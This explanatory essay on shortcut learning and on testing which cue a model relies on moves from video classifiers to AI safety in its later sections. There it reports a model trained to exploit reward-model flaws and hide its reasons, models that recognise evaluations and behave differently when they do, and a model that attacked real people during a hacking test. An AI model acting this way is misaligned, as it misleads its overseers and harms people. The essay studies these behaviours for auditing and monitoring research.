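More clips help in this example only because the scene rule makes more mistakes than the movement rule. If every clip of a baseball field in the collection showed baseball, the scene rule would need no more corrections than the movement rule, and it would give the shorter message no matter how many clips there were.

A common experiment on simplicity bias uses collages that combine a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset with a photograph from CIFAR-10. In training, both tiles predict the label, and standard networks tend to rely on the digit, which is much simpler. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) repeats this experiment with different activation functions, the formulas that units apply to their summed inputs. Networks with the usual function, ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, relied on the digit. However,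 the researchers could direct learning towards either tile with an activation function learned for that purpose.

This challenges the idea that the training algorithm inevitably produces shortcuts, since it can learn the harder tile first. It fits other work, summarised in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which found a preference for simple functions even in networks with random weights and traced it to activation functions such as ReLU. The new activation functions changed which cue was easy, but did not remove shortcut learning altogether.

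Applying all this to video is an inference. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that researchers have measured simplicity bias mainly in small models with low-dimensional inputs, whereas a video clip contains millions of numbers. A competing explanation is that many video networks start from weights learned on photographs, so they can detect grass before they have processed any video. Comparing otherwise identical networks with and without this pretraining would help to separate the two explanations.

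### Represented, used, and used reliably

The statement that a model "learned the concept" can mean at least three things, each of which requires different evidence.

1. The model represents the concept. Someone can read the movement from its activations, for example with a linear probe.
2. The answer depends on the concept. Changing the movement, or the activations that represent it, changes the answer.
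3. The answer keeps depending on the concept when other things change, such as the place, the clothing or the camera.

*Interpretability* (Minneker, 2026), a lecture on methods for studying networks, classifies probes as representational evidence and activation patching as causal evidence. The difference matters in V-JEPA 2, where erasing the temporal features did less harm than erasing other features.

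Designers usually care about the third claim, which the second does not imply. On Kinetics, Swin-T recognised far fewer of the actors in front of plain stripes when a motionless person from another action stood beside them. If it used movement to recognise the actors alone, it did not do so reliably enough to keep its accuracy when the other person was added. The third claim is also incomplete unless it specifies which changes it covers, because a model may follow the movement in any place and any clothing but still fail when the camera shakes.

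### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much each kind of test can contribute. A network might rely on the scene, the person's still appearance, or the movement. We assign each of these three hypotheses a starting probability of one third.

Each of the network's four tests uses one clip. The first clip is ordinary, the second has stripes in place of the background, and the third repeats a single frame of an ordinary clip. The fourth is a conflict video, in which a person in a judo suit dances on a judo mat. The table gives the assumed probability of a correct answer on each test under each hypothesis.

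| Test | Scene | Still appearance | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clip | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Replaced background | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Frozen frame | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Conflict | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

After each result, we multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that result under the hypothesis, then divide by the sum of these products over all hypotheses. Suppose the network is right on every clip except the frozen one, and the results are independent given the hypothesis.

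| After the result | Scene | Still appearance | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary clip, right | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Replaced background, right | 5.9% | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| Frozen frame, wrong | 2.2% | 17.8% | 80.0% |
| Conflict, right | 0.2% | 1.5% | 98.4% |

The ordinary clip does not help distinguish the three hypotheses, and neither would a million more like it, because all three predict the same result. Replacing the background separates the scene from the other two cues, but does not separate appearance from movement. The conflict video is the most informative of the four, since a correct answer is 15 times as likely if the network follows the movement as it is under either of the other hypotheses. If only the person and the place conflicted, as with a dancer pasted into a judo hall, the appearance and movement hypotheses would still predict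 the same answer.

The conclusions depend on the assumed probabilities. A network that uses static cues can also fail on a frozen clip, as C3D did, because it has never processed one. If such a network gets only 50% of frozen clips right instead of 80%, the probability of movement after the third test is 62% instead of 80%. Controls such as the generated clips of Huang and colleagues help to estimate these probabilities.

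Real networks also combine cues, so the three hypotheses are extremes. A fuller calculation would assign each cue a weight and estimate the weights from many clips.

### A hypothesis that nobody listed

Suppose the network relies on the rhythm of the clip, meaning how fast and how regularly the picture changes, whichever part of the body is moving. It would recognise dancing because dancers move to a beat. The rhythm remains when the background is replaced or the dancer wears a judo suit, but disappears when the clip is frozen. The rhythm hypothesis therefore predicts the same four probabilities as the movement hypothesis.

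If rhythm starts at 10% and the other three at 30% each, the same four results give

| Scene | Still appearance | Movement | Rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 24.7% |

Movement is still three times as probable as rhythm, as it was at the start. More clips of the same four kinds could push the probabilities of the scene and still-appearance hypotheses toward zero, but they could never raise the probability of movement above 75%. The 98.4% in the first calculation was correct only if the list of hypotheses was complete.

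Rhythm is easy to test once someone thinks of it, but thinking of it is difficult. Researchers could slow the dance down, or compare two dances with the same beat and different steps. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for the smell, the ability disappeared. Video research has similar cases. In a test of whether networks need the background, a rectangle of snow remained around the skier. Molmo2 passed tests of frame order by using position indices.

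### The CoinRun agent

The same problem arises for systems that act. CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent, rewarding it for collecting the coin. The character always started at the left and the coin was always at the far right, so the agent would earn the same reward whether it learned to get the coin or to go to the right.

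The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. This is a conflict test, and its result is easier to interpret than those of many conflict tests on video, because an agent confused by an unfamiliar level would probably stumble or stop, but this one played competently towards the wrong goal.

The test shows that the agent was not reliably pursuing the coin. It does not fully identify what the agent pursued instead, because two other rules, moving right and reaching the wall at the end of the level, usually lead to the same behaviour. When the researchers moved the coin in a few percent of the training levels, the failure became much less common. A few examples that separate two rules can therefore reduce a failure that many ordinary examples cannot, but the researchers had to know which two rules to separate.

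### An audit for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can find a hypothesis without being given it. They trained a language model to pursue an objective that its users would not want, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was.

The objective concerned reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws in this scoring, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and added artificial documents describing them to the training data. Further training rewarded the language model for exploiting most of the flaws and for not revealing why it did so. The model then also exploited the remaining flaws, which it had encountered only in the documents. This is evidence that the model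 had learned a general objective, to do whatever reward models score highly, rather than a collection of habits.

Three of the four teams found the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send the model questions and read its answers. The audit suggests that a model's behaviour alone can be a poor source of new hypotheses. But because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, their success does not show how much the weights contributed. The training data was also unusually helpful because it contained written descriptions of the flaws. A network that learns to rely on baseball fields has no such descriptions in its training data, although auditors could still find that nearly all the training clips with such a field show baseball.

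The audit also had a known right answer, which most work on video lacks. Researchers could test the methods from the earlier sections in the same way, by training one network to follow movement and another to follow rhythm, then asking other researchers who don't know which is which to tell them apart.

### Models that recognise a test

The comparison between video classifiers and recent language models is limited because a video classifier has no information about why it received a clip. It can learn to respond to features that mark a clip as a test, but only if its training included similar clips. The ALBAR network may have learned to do this, as it scored below chance on motionless clips.

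Language models can recognise tests that nobody trained them on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The model did not necessarily act on this possibility, so the figure does not show how often the test result was misleading.

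In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single task.

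Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling a model only that a task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation raised its success rate, and a wrong purpose lowered that rate. The line that peralice added may have worked partly because it also hinted at the purpose. Hsu and Arnesen also compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look either less safe or safer than it is.

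A model that behaves well everywhere and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test give the same results on any test the second recognises. By Bayes' rule, passing such a test does not change the odds between them. Comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen do, can distinguish them.

What a model writes about being tested doesn't reliably explain why it acted, either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a test of its hacking skills. In reconstructions, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

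### What interpretability can add

Interpretability, the study of networks' internals, can suggest hypotheses that no one had thought of and provide evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this independent evidence as one reason Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is investing in monitors that inspect a model's activations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its text may reveal less.

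According to the same update, Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full account of how a network works, but now prioritizes research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A full account would be the most direct answer to the problem of the unlisted hypothesis because it would show every cue the network uses, whereas partial tools can find a cue but cannot rule out others.

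Current methods for reading concepts from a model's inner layers also produce errors. One of them, the J-lens, measures how a small change in the activations would affect the model's output and averages the result over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, discards the groups that give poor readings, and then filters out spurious words. It did better in their evaluations, but this kind of filter could also remove a correct reading that looks strange.

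The earlier distinction between a concept that a model represents and one that affects its answer also applies to readings from inside a model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, in which a judge model used internal readings to assess audit transcripts. In 43% of them, the judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. cheema objects that the report hardly estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The judge only observed the readings alongside the choice. To measure the effect, researchers would have to suppress the activations that represent being tested, rerun the same audits, and compare the results with those from suppressing other activations of similar size.
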